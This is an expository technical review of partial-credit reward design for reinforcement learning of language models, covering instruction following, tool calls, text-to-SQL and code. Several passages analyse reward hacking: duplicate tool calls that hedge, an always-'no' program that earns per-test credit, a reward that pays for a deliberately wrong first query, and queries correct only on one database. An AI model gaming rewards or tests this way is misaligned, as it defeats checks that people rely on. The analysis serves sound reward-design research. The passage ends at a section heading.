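To test the theory on language models, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode switched off, to follow two instructions at once. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each, drawn from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met. The all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

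Training used GRPO with 16 prompts per step and a large group of 96 attempts per prompt, or about 1.5 million attempts over 1,000 steps.

The outcome depended on the gap between the two starting probabilities. When the untrained model satisfied one constraint noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses, and runs differed even with the same random seed because GPU computation isn't fully deterministic. When the starting probabilities were similar, as with a pair that required exactly 13 numbers and each word on a new line, both rewards tended to work.

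The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, trained on other pairs with groups of 64 and 32. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative, so the experiments show that partial credit can stall a small model but don't establish how often this happens. They also measured success on the training batches, so the results reflect learning speed more than performance on new prompts.

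In GRPO, the stall can be seen as partial credit turning into an all-or-nothing reward. Once every attempt satisfies the easy constraint, each earns either 0.5 or 1. After normalisation, the updates are the same as for rewards of 0 and 1 on the hard constraint alone. Further progress then depends on how often the policy still satisfies the hard constraint. If training has made that rarer, as it did to the correct output in the worked example, the policy is less likely to learn it than when training started.

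However, a large gap in starting probabilities does not always cause a stall. In an appendix, Shang and colleagues give two more pairs for Qwen3-1.7B where one constraint started much easier and partial credit still taught both quickly. In one pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list, and the all-or-nothing reward also worked. In the other, the model had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50 while printing only multiples of 7. The all-or-nothing reward failed on this pair, as it often did when the chance of meeting both constraints started near zero.

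Partial credit has a clear advantage in that situation. Suppose the model meets an easy constraint in half of its attempts and a hard one in 1%, independently. It then meets both in 0.5% of attempts. Partial credit rewards every attempt that meets the hard constraint, whereas an all-or-nothing reward counts only half of them. The difference is larger if meeting one constraint makes the other less likely. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work that began with partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward. When fully correct outputs were almost absent at first, this did better than using an all-or-nothing reward from the start.

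### Partial credit as protection against a noisy judge

Partial credit can help for a different reason when another language model does the scoring. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues trained Command R7B, Cohere's model of about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 56,000 instruction-following prompts. One model turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, another judged Command R7B's responses against the checklist, and the reward was the share of items passed.

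With a 20-billion-parameter judge, checklist training raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 73.9% to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% when the same judge gave one verdict on the whole response. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the checklist reached 85.0% and the single verdict 85.6%, a difference of about three of the test's 541 prompts.

Dash and colleagues explain that averaging several judgments cancels some of the judge's mistakes if the judgments are sufficiently independent, but a response can then score highly while still failing the request. In their example, a request for two mystery books has five requirements, and an answer that leaves out both authors earns 0.8. The results fit this account, since the checklist's lead disappeared with the larger and presumably more accurate judge. A program that compares fields exactly makes no such random errors, so scoring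 JSON records field by field gains nothing from averaging. The model's starting score was 73.9%, so it was also far from starved of reward.

### When half-right outputs lead to correct ones

The growth rule above treats every output as unrelated to every other. Real models share parameters across outputs, so making one response more likely also affects similar responses. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a feature vector $\phi(y)$. The general rule adds a term for every other output $z$:

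$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z \ne y} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $\|\phi(y)\|^2$ is the squared length of $\phi(y)$, and the inner product $\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$ measures similarity. Raising $z$ also raises $y$ when the inner product is positive and lowers $y$ when it is negative.

If all vectors in the half-credit example have length 1 and the half-right and correct outputs have a similarity of 0.5, the correct output also receives half of the half-right output's push of 0.116. This raises its total push from 0.0079 to 0.066, so its probability rises from the start, as it would with any similarity above about 0.35. Once the average reward passes 0.5, however, the half-right output's advantage becomes negative, and so does the push it gives the correct output.

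Shang and colleagues prove that when the inner product is negative, the stall lasts longer, and training from some starting policies never reaches the correct output. When it is positive and the vectors meet some further conditions, the half-right output causes no comparable delay. If the two outputs are similar enough, removing the partial credit can prevent the policy from learning the correct output, because each update against the half-right output also makes the correct one less likely.

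In a structured record, similarity depends on whether the model can change one field without changing the others. Suppose a rule gives 0.2 for each correct field in the calendar record, and the model gets the four fields other than duration right half the time. In those records, it writes a duration of 180 in 80% of cases and the correct 30 in 2%. The record with 180 is then 40 times as common as the fully correct one, as in the worked example.

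Among the records with the other four fields right, a wrong duration earns 0.8 and the right one earns 1, for an average of 0.804. Records with 30 therefore score 0.196 above average, and those with 180 score 0.004 below it. If the duration can change independently of the other fields, the average update makes 30 more likely and 180 less likely, so the policy doesn't get stuck at 180. But if no attempt in a particular group contains 30, a record with four correct fields usually gets a positive advantage, and the update reinforces its wrong duration along with the rest.

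This may explain part of the contrast between the IFBench pairs. A response that starts with a verb is usually ordinary prose, and making such responses more likely does little to produce words in alphabetical order. Alphabetical order also restricts every word, whereas the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50 are six fixed numbers that the model can add after a suitable opening.

### Potential-based shaping

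Researchers added intermediate rewards to reinforcement learning long before language models, sometimes with strange results. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent received a reward for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

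Klassen illustrates the problem with a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives +100, and a forward step gives a bonus of +3. A step forward and a step back therefore add up to +2 − 1 = +1, so going back and forth forever earns more reward than finishing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. A designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state $s$ is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

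$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. On the track, if $\gamma = 1$ and each forward step raises the potential by 3, each backward step costs an extra 3. The round trip now nets −2. Adding such a reward never changes which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed the converse: any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe.)

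The reason becomes clear when the extra rewards are added up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does this for a run that starts in state $s_0$ and ends after $N$ steps in state $s_N$. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. If $U$ is the original total reward, the new total is

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

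The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the policy does, but the final potential depends on which ending the policy reaches. Grześ therefore requires $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ and gives an example without this requirement, in which one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the ending with zero reward more attractive for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

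For a language model that gets one reward for a complete output, the calculation is very short. The prompt $x$ is the starting state, writing the output is the only step, and the finished output is the end. Its potential has to be 0, so the extra reward is

$$F = \gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$$

The extra reward is the same for every attempt at the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. Giving a half-right record 0.5 and a wrong one 0 would amount to giving finished outputs different potentials, which the condition rules out. Potential-based shaping therefore does not justify partial credit on complete outputs.

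Potential-based shaping has no effect if the trainer sums all the rewards for an output into one score, even if it treats every token as a separate step. Suppose the potential rises by 0.2 whenever the model completes a correct field, with no discounting. For a record with four correct fields, the shaping rewards add up to +0.8 as the model writes it, followed by −0.8 at the end when the potential returns to 0. The total is 0, the same as for an empty record. Shaping can only affect training if the algorithm gives different steps different advantages, for example by using a critic that estimates the value of unfinished outputs.

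Partial credit can leave the best policy unchanged, which is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues. On a prompt with a known answer, giving 0.5 for a half-right output and 1 for a correct one does not change the best policy, as in the worked example, but it does change how the other policies rank. A policy that is always half-right earns 0.5, while one that is fully correct 30% of the time and wrong otherwise earns 0.3 on average. The first policy therefore ranks higher, even though the second is better by the true measure of success.

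Preserving the best policy does not guarantee fast learning either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several older algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. The speed of learning then depends on how good those estimates are. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration. Shang and colleagues add that a reward can misrank policies without doing much harm, because a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never produces has little effect on training.

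## Partial credit for tool calls, SQL and code

Verma's condition for partial credit is that a higher score must require getting closer to the right answer. This is easy to meet for a tool call with four of its five arguments right, because only one argument needs fixing. It is harder for a database query, where changing one word can change every row returned, and for code, where a program can pass most of its tests without containing any of the intended algorithm. Each task also has parts that a policy can get right without getting closer to a correct answer, and a scoring rule that rewards them will train the policy to get those parts right.

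### Scoring a tool call

A tool call names a function and fills in its parameters. *ToolRL* adds up three scores for it. The first is the overlap between the tool names in the output and those in the reference, meaning the number of shared names divided by the number of names that appear in either. The second is the same overlap for the parameter names of each call. The third counts the parameters whose values are exactly right. If $R$ is the total and $S$ the highest total possible, the correctness reward is

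$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R}{S} - 3$$

which runs from −3 to 3. A separate format reward adds 0 or 1.

Suppose the calendar record is now a call to a tool named `create_event`, with the same five fields as parameters. The highest total is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7.

| Call | Tool name | Parameter names | Values | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 3.00 |
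| Duration 180 instead of 30 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2.14 |
| Topic left out | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Right names, five wrong values | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1.29 |
| Wrong tool, five right values | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.14 |
| No call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.00 |

The fifth row looks wrong. The published formula scores the parameters independently of the tool name, so calling the wrong tool loses no more credit than getting the duration wrong.

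The formula as written also allows hedging. If a policy sends two `create_event` calls, one with a duration of 30 and one with 180, the scorer pairs the reference with the better call and does not penalize the other. The policy earns the full 3 points even though the calendar ends up with two meetings. There is no sign that the trained models exploited this.

*ToolRL* tests how much detail the reward needs by training three small models with four versions of the correctness reward, using groups of four attempts. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark.

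| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 19.4% | 33.0% | 22.1% |
| Original, with partial overlap of names | 46.2% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Names must match exactly, values count singly | 40.7% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
| All arguments of a call must match | 37.7% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 36.7% | 51.4% | 36.0% |

The two models with the lowest starting accuracy scored 9.5 and 8.2 points higher with the original reward than with the all-or-nothing one. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had a higher starting accuracy, the difference was 1.6 points.

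The subscores make the Llama result more convincing than the one for the smallest Qwen model. On the part of the benchmark that checks the structure of simple calls, Llama scored 74% with the original reward and 52% with all-or-nothing, so it did learn to write better calls. The smallest Qwen model scored 78% and 76% on that part. Its large gap came mostly from the realistic calls and from recognising when none of the available tools is relevant. On the relevance test, it scored 56% with the original reward and 12% with all-or-nothing, though it isn't obvious why finer scoring of calls should teach a model when to make no call. That subscore was also fragile, falling to 5% when the team kept the original correctness reward and added a bonus for longer reasoning.

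In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, the partial credit that made the model worse gave no points for arguments. A model that already gets most calls right usually gets the tags and the function name right, so the extra points rewarded what it could already do. In *ToolRL*, by contrast, five of the seven points in the calendar example depend on argument values.

### Multiplying the parts

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, multiplies the parts of the score instead of adding them:

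$$R_{\text{correct}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The first factor is 0 if the output contains a tool name that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. The second is the share of required tools that the model called, and the third is the accuracy of the parameters, measured by running the calls in a test environment. A call to the wrong tool now earns 0 regardless of its parameters. A call to the right tool with four of five parameters correct would still earn about 0.8.

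Liu compared the two rules on Qwen3-14B, which is larger than the small models covered here, in a system that answers financial advisers' questions. When the parts of the reward were multiplied, 15% of tool calls were faulty and the model completed 88% of tasks, compared with 22% and 80% when they were added. The reward was otherwise the same in both runs, but the benchmark was private and had only 500 queries. According to Liu, the model trained with added parts made up for choosing the wrong tools by scoring well on parameters.

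An all-or-nothing reward gave 21% and 82%. Adding partial credit was therefore slightly worse than giving none, and multiplying it was better than both. The all-or-nothing run may also have lacked separate efficiency and regulatory compliance terms, but removing either term from the full reward lowered task completion by only 1 to 3 points.

Multiplication brings back some of the reward sparsity that partial credit is meant to fix, because a policy that rarely picks the right tool gets 0 on nearly every attempt. This was not a problem here because, after a round of supervised training, 45% of attempts already had a correctness reward above 0. If all queries were equally hard, about 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain both zero and nonzero rewards.

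### Rewarding SQL that looks right

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. In text-to-SQL, the model writes a query from a question and a description of the database's tables and columns (the schema). Benchmarks such as BIRD and Spider measure execution accuracy by running that query and a reference query on the same database and comparing the rows they return.

In *Reasoning-SQL*, Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward based only on execution is too sparse, because a nearly correct query earns the same 0 as a useless one. They add points when a query runs without an error, for using the reference query's tables and columns, for sharing pairs of neighbouring words with that query, and for format. A language model also judges queries that return the wrong rows. The execution-based reward has a weight of 3, the judge's score 2 and every other part 1.

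*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how these parts can conflict with the result. The question is how many female students are enrolled, and the reference query counts the students whose gender is recorded as "F". Query A is identical except that it looks for "Female", so it returns zero. Query B returns the right count but joins two unnecessary tables. If every part runs from 0 to 1 before weighting, the scores are roughly as follows.

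| Part (weight) | Query A, wrong rows | Query B, right rows |
|---|---|---|
| Execution (3) | 0 | 3 |
| Runs without error (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Format (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Tables and columns (1) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Word pairs (1) | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Judge (2) | 0 to 2 | not used |
| Total | 3.75 to 5.75 | 5.6 |

Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights to keep a wrong query from ever outscoring a right one. But the scores in this example are close, and a judge that gave Query A nearly full marks would reverse their order.

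The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The model scored 58.7% before training and 62.3% after training with execution reward alone. Adding the partial-credit rewards in turn raised the score to 62.8% with points for running without an error, 63.1% with the table-and-column points, 63.8% with the word-pair points and 64.0% with the judge. Together they added 1.7 percentage points, or 26 questions. No single reward added more than about 10 questions, which is too few to rank them against each other.

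Each added part of the reward improved the quantity it measured, but these gains only partly carried over to correct answers. The word-pair reward raised overlap with the reference queries by 3.9 points, while execution accuracy rose by 0.65.

### The case for the execution result

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, take the opposite view. Their reward is 1 if the query returns the right rows, 0.1 if it runs but returns the wrong ones, and 0 if it fails to run. They report that finer-grained rewards made models "lazy", settling for short-term points instead of correct queries, but they give no numbers for this.

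The 0.1 reward for a query that runs has a larger effect than its size suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Suppose six of eight queries run but return the wrong rows, and two fail to run. The six each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two get −1.73, exactly as if the rewards had been 1 and 0, so the policy learns to write queries that run. If one of the six had been correct, it would get +2.62, the other five would get −0.28, and the two that fail would get −0.60. A small partial reward therefore guides training when a group has no correct attempt, and has much less influence when it has one. That makes it a reasonable compromise, although it keeps rewarding valid but wrong queries on prompts where the policy never succeeds.

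To compare their approach with partial credit, Yao and colleagues retrained a 14-billion-parameter model on BIRD's training questions alone and used published results from Pourreza and colleagues for the partial-credit model. They report that their own model scored 66.5% on BIRD, compared with 64.2% for the partial-credit model, and 87.2% on Spider, compared with 81.4%.

The 64.2% appears to be the wrong number. In the original paper, it is the score of an untrained 14-billion-parameter model that Pourreza and colleagues prompted with a few examples of the reasoning style their trained model had developed. The model they trained with all the partial rewards scored 65.3%, which cuts the lead on BIRD from 2.3 points to 1.2.

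The two systems also differed in more than their rewards. Yao and colleagues removed training questions whose reference query returned nothing, while Pourreza and colleagues removed those that two large language models had flagged as incorrect. Pourreza and colleagues also used Gemini 1.5 Pro to cut the schema down to the relevant tables before passing it to their model, in both training and testing. That should have favoured their system, yet the system with the simpler reward scored higher.

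Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the two approaches scored almost the same on BIRD, with 63.9% for the execution reward and 64.0% for partial credit. Even this comparison is uneven because of the Gemini filter. Yao and colleagues report that the untrained model scores 58.7% with the filter but only 50.9% without it.

Other choices had effects as large as the disputed one. A better prompt raised the score of Yao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model from 67.9% to 70.5%, and filtering a set of synthetic training questions raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.6% to 66.5%. Leaderboard positions are therefore weak evidence about rewards. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* once led BIRD's ranking of single models with a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 71.8%. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists a later Databricks model of the same size, also trained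 with simple rewards, at 73.6%.

Pourreza and colleagues ran the only controlled comparison in this dispute, at 7 billion parameters, and it slightly favours partial credit. It provides little evidence about weaker models, for which sparse rewards should be a bigger problem.

Partial credit can also depend on the rows a query returns instead of its text. *Think2SQL* takes this approach and reports that a graded reward based on execution results clearly outperformed an all-or-nothing one for Qwen3 models. The measures described in the survey are precision, recall and cardinality (the number of rows returned). If the right answer has four rows and a query returns those four plus one more, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. Unlike word overlap, these measures don't penalise a correct query for being written differently. They can't help when the answer is a single number, as in the question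 about female students. A query that returns a whole table can also reach full recall, so the reward has to include precision or the number of rows too.

### Errors that leave the result unchanged

Query B above returns the right count, so an execution reward gives it full marks despite the needless joins. Those joins make the query slower and more likely to break when someone changes the database. Nair and colleagues measure how well a reward $R$ detects a type of error $e$ by the difference in average reward between queries with and without it:

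$$\text{sensitivity}(R, e) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no } e]\,\bigr|$$

If the difference is 0, queries with the error have the same average advantage as queries without it, so training does not systematically discourage the error.

They illustrate this with a simulation. The simulated policy consists of two numbers rather than a language model. One is the probability of an error in a filter condition (a predicate error), which starts at 0.3, and the other is the probability of an error in a join, which starts at 0.2. GRPO adjusts both using 16 groups of eight attempts per step. Predicate errors change the query's result 90% of the time. When join errors never changed the result, 2,000 steps of training on execution alone reduced the predicate error rate to 0.004 but left the join error rate at 0.20.

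Much of this outcome follows from the simulation's design. The reward cannot depend on an error that never affects the result, and the two error probabilities are independent, so fixing one kind of error can't fix the other. In a real model, both would depend on shared parameters, and training might reduce needless joins as a side effect. The simulation is more informative about errors that sometimes affect the result. When 30% of join errors changed the result, execution reward reduced the join error rate to 0.054 by step 500. Adding error detectors to the reward reduced it to 0.021 with perfect detectors and 0.033 with noisy ones.

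The partial rewards from *Reasoning-SQL* would not help much with these errors. Nair and colleagues estimate that adding them raises the sensitivity to join errors from 0.31 to 0.34 and to structural errors, such as unnecessary subqueries, from 0.08 to 0.10. The estimates are rough because they come from published error counts for four systems that prompt a large model.

A query can also return the right result by coincidence, as when a faulty condition happens to select the right rows from one particular database. Spider's stricter test runs each query on several versions of the database. In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to their own reproduction of SQL-R1, an earlier method that rewards execution together with syntax, length and format. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on the ordinary test and 73.8% on the strict one. After training,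 its ordinary score rose to 81.8%, but its strict score fell to 67.6%. The model had apparently learned to write some queries that were right only on the database at hand. This is a single reproduction, but it shows that a reward based on the final result can also be hacked.

### Paying for steps towards a query

When a model works in several steps, a designer can reward the early ones separately. In *TRUST-SQL*, Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models that don't see the schema at first. The models have to explore the database and state which tables and columns they need before writing the query. The execution reward is 1 for a query that returns the right rows, 0.2 for one that runs but returns the wrong rows, and 0 otherwise.

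Jian and colleagues tried adding a schema reward for naming exactly the right tables and columns, apparently with their 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on BIRD was 60.9% with only the execution and format rewards, and fell to 58.7% when they added the schema reward to the final score. It rose to 64.5% when they computed a separate advantage for the schema reward, applied it only to the text up to the point where the model named the tables, and gave the reward only if the final query was correct.

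Keeping the separate advantage but giving the schema reward whether or not the query worked lowered accuracy to 52.7%. The model also took more steps, 6.7 on average instead of 5.6, because it kept exploring the database. Naming the right tables is a step towards a correct query, but the model could get that reward without finishing the task. Giving the schema reward only when the query worked removed this problem. This kind of condition is called a gate, and later sections discuss gates in general.

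*Progress-SQL* rewards improvement across attempts. During training, the model writes up to four queries for a question and gets feedback after each wrong one. Each query gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its structure and wording match the reference, and the reward includes the rise in that score from the first query to the last. A trajectory with no improvement gets −0.25. A correct query gets 2 points on the first try, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth.

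Rewarding the difference between two scores resembles potential-based shaping. In shaping, the prompt fixes the starting potential, but here the policy writes the first query and can increase the difference by starting with a bad one. Under the published formula, leaving aside the terms for format and for queries that run, a correct first query earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. A wrong first query followed by a correct second one earns 1 plus the improvement, which is more only if the improvement exceeds 0.75.

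Without the reduction for later tries, the second route would earn 2 plus the improvement, which is always more than the reward for getting the query right at once. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. Its accuracy on BIRD, measured on a single query without feedback, was 47.5%, compared with 64.3% with the full reward and 52.3% before training. They attribute the drop to the model relying on feedback to repair its queries. The arithmetic suggests that the reward also encouraged the model to get its first query wrong.

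With the reduction in place, the similarity scores did help. Accuracy fell to 61.6% without the structural score and to 62.1% without the wording score.

### Credit per passed test

Partial credit is natural for programs because each test in a test suite passes or fails separately. The simplest graded reward is the fraction of tests passed.

A policy can raise the share of tests it passes without solving the problem. If a problem asks for yes or no and 12 of its 20 tests expect "no", a one-line program that always prints "no" earns a reward of 0.6. A program with the right algorithm but an arithmetic bug might pass fewer tests. DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model released in 2025, was trained without partial rewards because its developers were concerned that a model rewarded for each passed test would learn to print the answers to public tests or pass only simple edge cases.

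Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, find that partial credit can hurt even when the model doesn't cheat. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, using either the share of tests passed or an all-or-nothing score as the reward. Partial credit left far fewer groups without a signal, but the model trained with it solved fewer problems in the end.

Their explanation is that most tests are easy. On TACO, a large collection of programming problems, they looked at how often each test passed before training. For 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were ones that Qwen3-8B already passed over 80% of the time. To see why this matters, let $p_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\rho_j$ the share of attempts that pass test $j$, and $w_j$ the weight of the test. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

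$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(p_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

A test that every attempt passes contributes nothing, because $p_{ij}$ and $\rho_j$ are both 1. But tests that most attempts pass and a few fail do contribute, and there are many of them, so together they can outweigh the one or two hard tests that would show real progress.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem with nine easy tests and one hard test. Each easy test is passed by nine attempts, and the hard test by only one. Attempt A passes all nine easy tests but fails the hard one. Attempt B passes the hard test but fails one easy test. Both pass 90% of the tests, against a group average of 82%, so both get the same advantage of +0.08, even though only B solved the difficult part.

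Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, changes the weights to

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

Here $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a pass rate close to that of test $j$, so tests with similar pass rates share weight. The exponential gives extra weight to tests that few attempts pass, and $\alpha$ sets how much. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by very small numbers. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, each easy test has a weight of about 0.045 and the hard test about 0.90. Attempt A now gets −0.05 and attempt B gets +0.81.

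Even with the reweighting, a program can pass a test without being any closer to a correct solution. The always-"no" program now earns more if it passes a test that few other attempts pass. VeRPO therefore adds a second advantage, computed from an all-or-nothing reward for passing the whole test suite. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.8 percentage points in the share of problems solved on the first attempt, compared with all-or-nothing rewards and learned reward models.

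### Sound reasoning with the wrong label

Designers of fact-checking rewards have to decide whether a wrong answer should ever outscore a right one. SEVA, the fact-checking system mentioned earlier, rewards the reasoning process as well as the final label. An attempt with sound reasoning and the wrong label can therefore score higher than one that reached the right label by luck.

One reason for this order is that labels are easy to guess. If a claim is either supported or refuted, a random guess is right half the time, and an all-or-nothing reward reinforces careless reasoning that led to a lucky guess as strongly as careful reasoning. A ten-field record is much harder to guess, so this problem is specific to tasks with few possible answers. Reference labels can also be wrong, in which case a well-reasoned answer that disagrees with the label may be the better one.

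One argument against rewarding sound reasoning more than the right label is that the label is the only part a program can check exactly. Scoring the reasoning takes another model or an indirect measure, and the policy can learn to produce whatever scores well. This weighting can also reinforce wrong labels. Suppose sound reasoning is worth 0.6 and the right label 0.4, and a group contains four attempts with sound reasoning and the wrong label and four with poor reasoning and the right one. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, and the update makes the wrong label more likely.

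That harm disappears when some attempts in the group get both parts right, because they earn 1 and score highest. The order is therefore defensible if sound reasoning usually leads to the right label and a reliable scorer judges the reasoning. On prompts where careful attempts are consistently wrong, scoring them above correct ones trains the model to repeat the error. Pourreza and colleagues ruled out this order for SQL, where a wrong query is much less likely to return the right rows by luck.

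### Where partial credit helped

The tool-call and SQL comparisons can be ordered by how well each model did before reinforcement learning. They use different benchmarks, so the score differences between rewards within each comparison matter more than the scores themselves. The starting score for *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* is approximate.

| Comparison | Before | With partial credit | Without it | Difference |
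|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolRL*, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19% | 46.2% | 36.7% | +9.5 |
| *ToolRL*, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 44.1% | 36.0% | +8.2 |
| *ToolRL*, Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 53.0% | 51.4% | +1.6 |
| Jian and colleagues, schema points added to the final score | 46% | 58.7% | 60.9% | −2.2 |
| Pourreza and colleagues, 7B | 59% | 64.0% | 62.3% | +1.7 |
| *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, 7B | over 60% | 76.6% | 80.4% | −3.8 |
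| Liu, parts added, 14B | 68% | 80% | 82% | −2 |
| Liu, parts multiplied, 14B | 68% | 88% | 82% | +6 |

The two largest gains came from the models with the lowest starting accuracy. This fits the earlier account of starvation under all-or-nothing rewards.

Among the models that started above 40%, partial credit helped in some cases and hurt in others, apparently depending on what earned the points. It hurt when it rewarded parts the model could already produce, tables named on the way to a query that might still fail, or good arguments in a call to the wrong tool. Liu's two runs are the best evidence, because they used the same model and scored the same parts. Partial credit did slightly worse than all-or-nothing reward in the first run, but clearly better once choosing the wrong tool cancelled the credit for the other parts. The checklist rewards of Dash and colleagues helped for a different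 reason, by averaging out a judge's mistakes.

The low-starting models in the table all come from one project with one well-matched scoring rule, so we can't separate the effect of a weak start from the effect of good partial credit. A useful test would run both kinds of reward on a weaker model in another task. Pourreza and colleagues came close when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with all the partial rewards and raised its accuracy on BIRD from 45.2% to 58.7%, but they reported the comparison with an execution-only reward just for the 7-billion-parameter model.

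## Format points that can be earned without a correct answer

Format points are partial credit for something that doesn't depend on the answer at all. In the simplest version, the scoring program adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the correctness reward whenever the tags are in place or the JSON parses:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + b \ \text{ if the format is right}, \qquad r = r_{\text{correct}} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

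Under GRPO, even a small format bonus $b$ can have a large effect on prompts the model never solves. Designers tend to keep $b$ small because they expect a bonus of 0.1 to do little next to a correctness reward of 1, which is true for prompts the model sometimes solves.

### A small bonus on a hard prompt

Suppose all eight attempts at a prompt are wrong, and three of them are well formatted. With a bonus of 0.1, the mean reward is 0.3/8 = 0.0375 and the standard deviation is $0.1 \times \sqrt{15}/8 \approx 0.0484$. The advantages are

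$$\frac{0.1 - 0.0375}{0.0484} \approx +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - 0.0375}{0.0484} \approx -0.77$$

Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the mean and the standard deviation ten times larger but does not change either advantage, because the bonus is the only difference between these attempts and its size cancels out. If one attempt in the group is correct, the size of the bonus does affect the advantages.

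| Group | Attempts | Advantage, bonus 0.1 | Advantage, bonus 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 3 well formatted | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| All wrong | 5 badly formatted | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| One correct | 1 correct and well formatted | +2.62 | +1.98 |
| One correct | 3 wrong but well formatted | −0.21 | +0.54 |
| One correct | 4 wrong and badly formatted | −0.50 | −0.90 |

When a group contains a correct attempt, training with the small bonus makes well-formatted wrong answers less likely, as intended, while the large bonus still makes them more likely. Keeping $b$ small therefore helps, but only in groups that contain a correct attempt.

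Such groups can be rare. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time and formats 40% of its attempts correctly, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and nearly all of those contain both good and bad formatting. Format alone therefore determines the update in about 91% of groups. The memory agent described earlier spent several hundred steps in this state.

Every token in a well-formatted wrong attempt gets the same +1.29 as the tags, including the faulty reasoning and the wrong answer, so training also reinforces whatever else well-formatted attempts have in common. For example, if short answers are more likely than long ones to have closed tags, the policy learns to write short answers.

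Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so it gives advantages of +0.0625 and −0.0375 in the all-wrong group, a tenth of what a bonus of 1.0 would give. That restores some of the protection, but perhaps not all of it. The widely used optimiser Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a long stretch of small format-only gradients can still produce steps of normal size.

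The effect at least ends by itself once every attempt is well formatted, because the bonus is then the same for all of them and cancels out.

### Correctness and format as competing pulls

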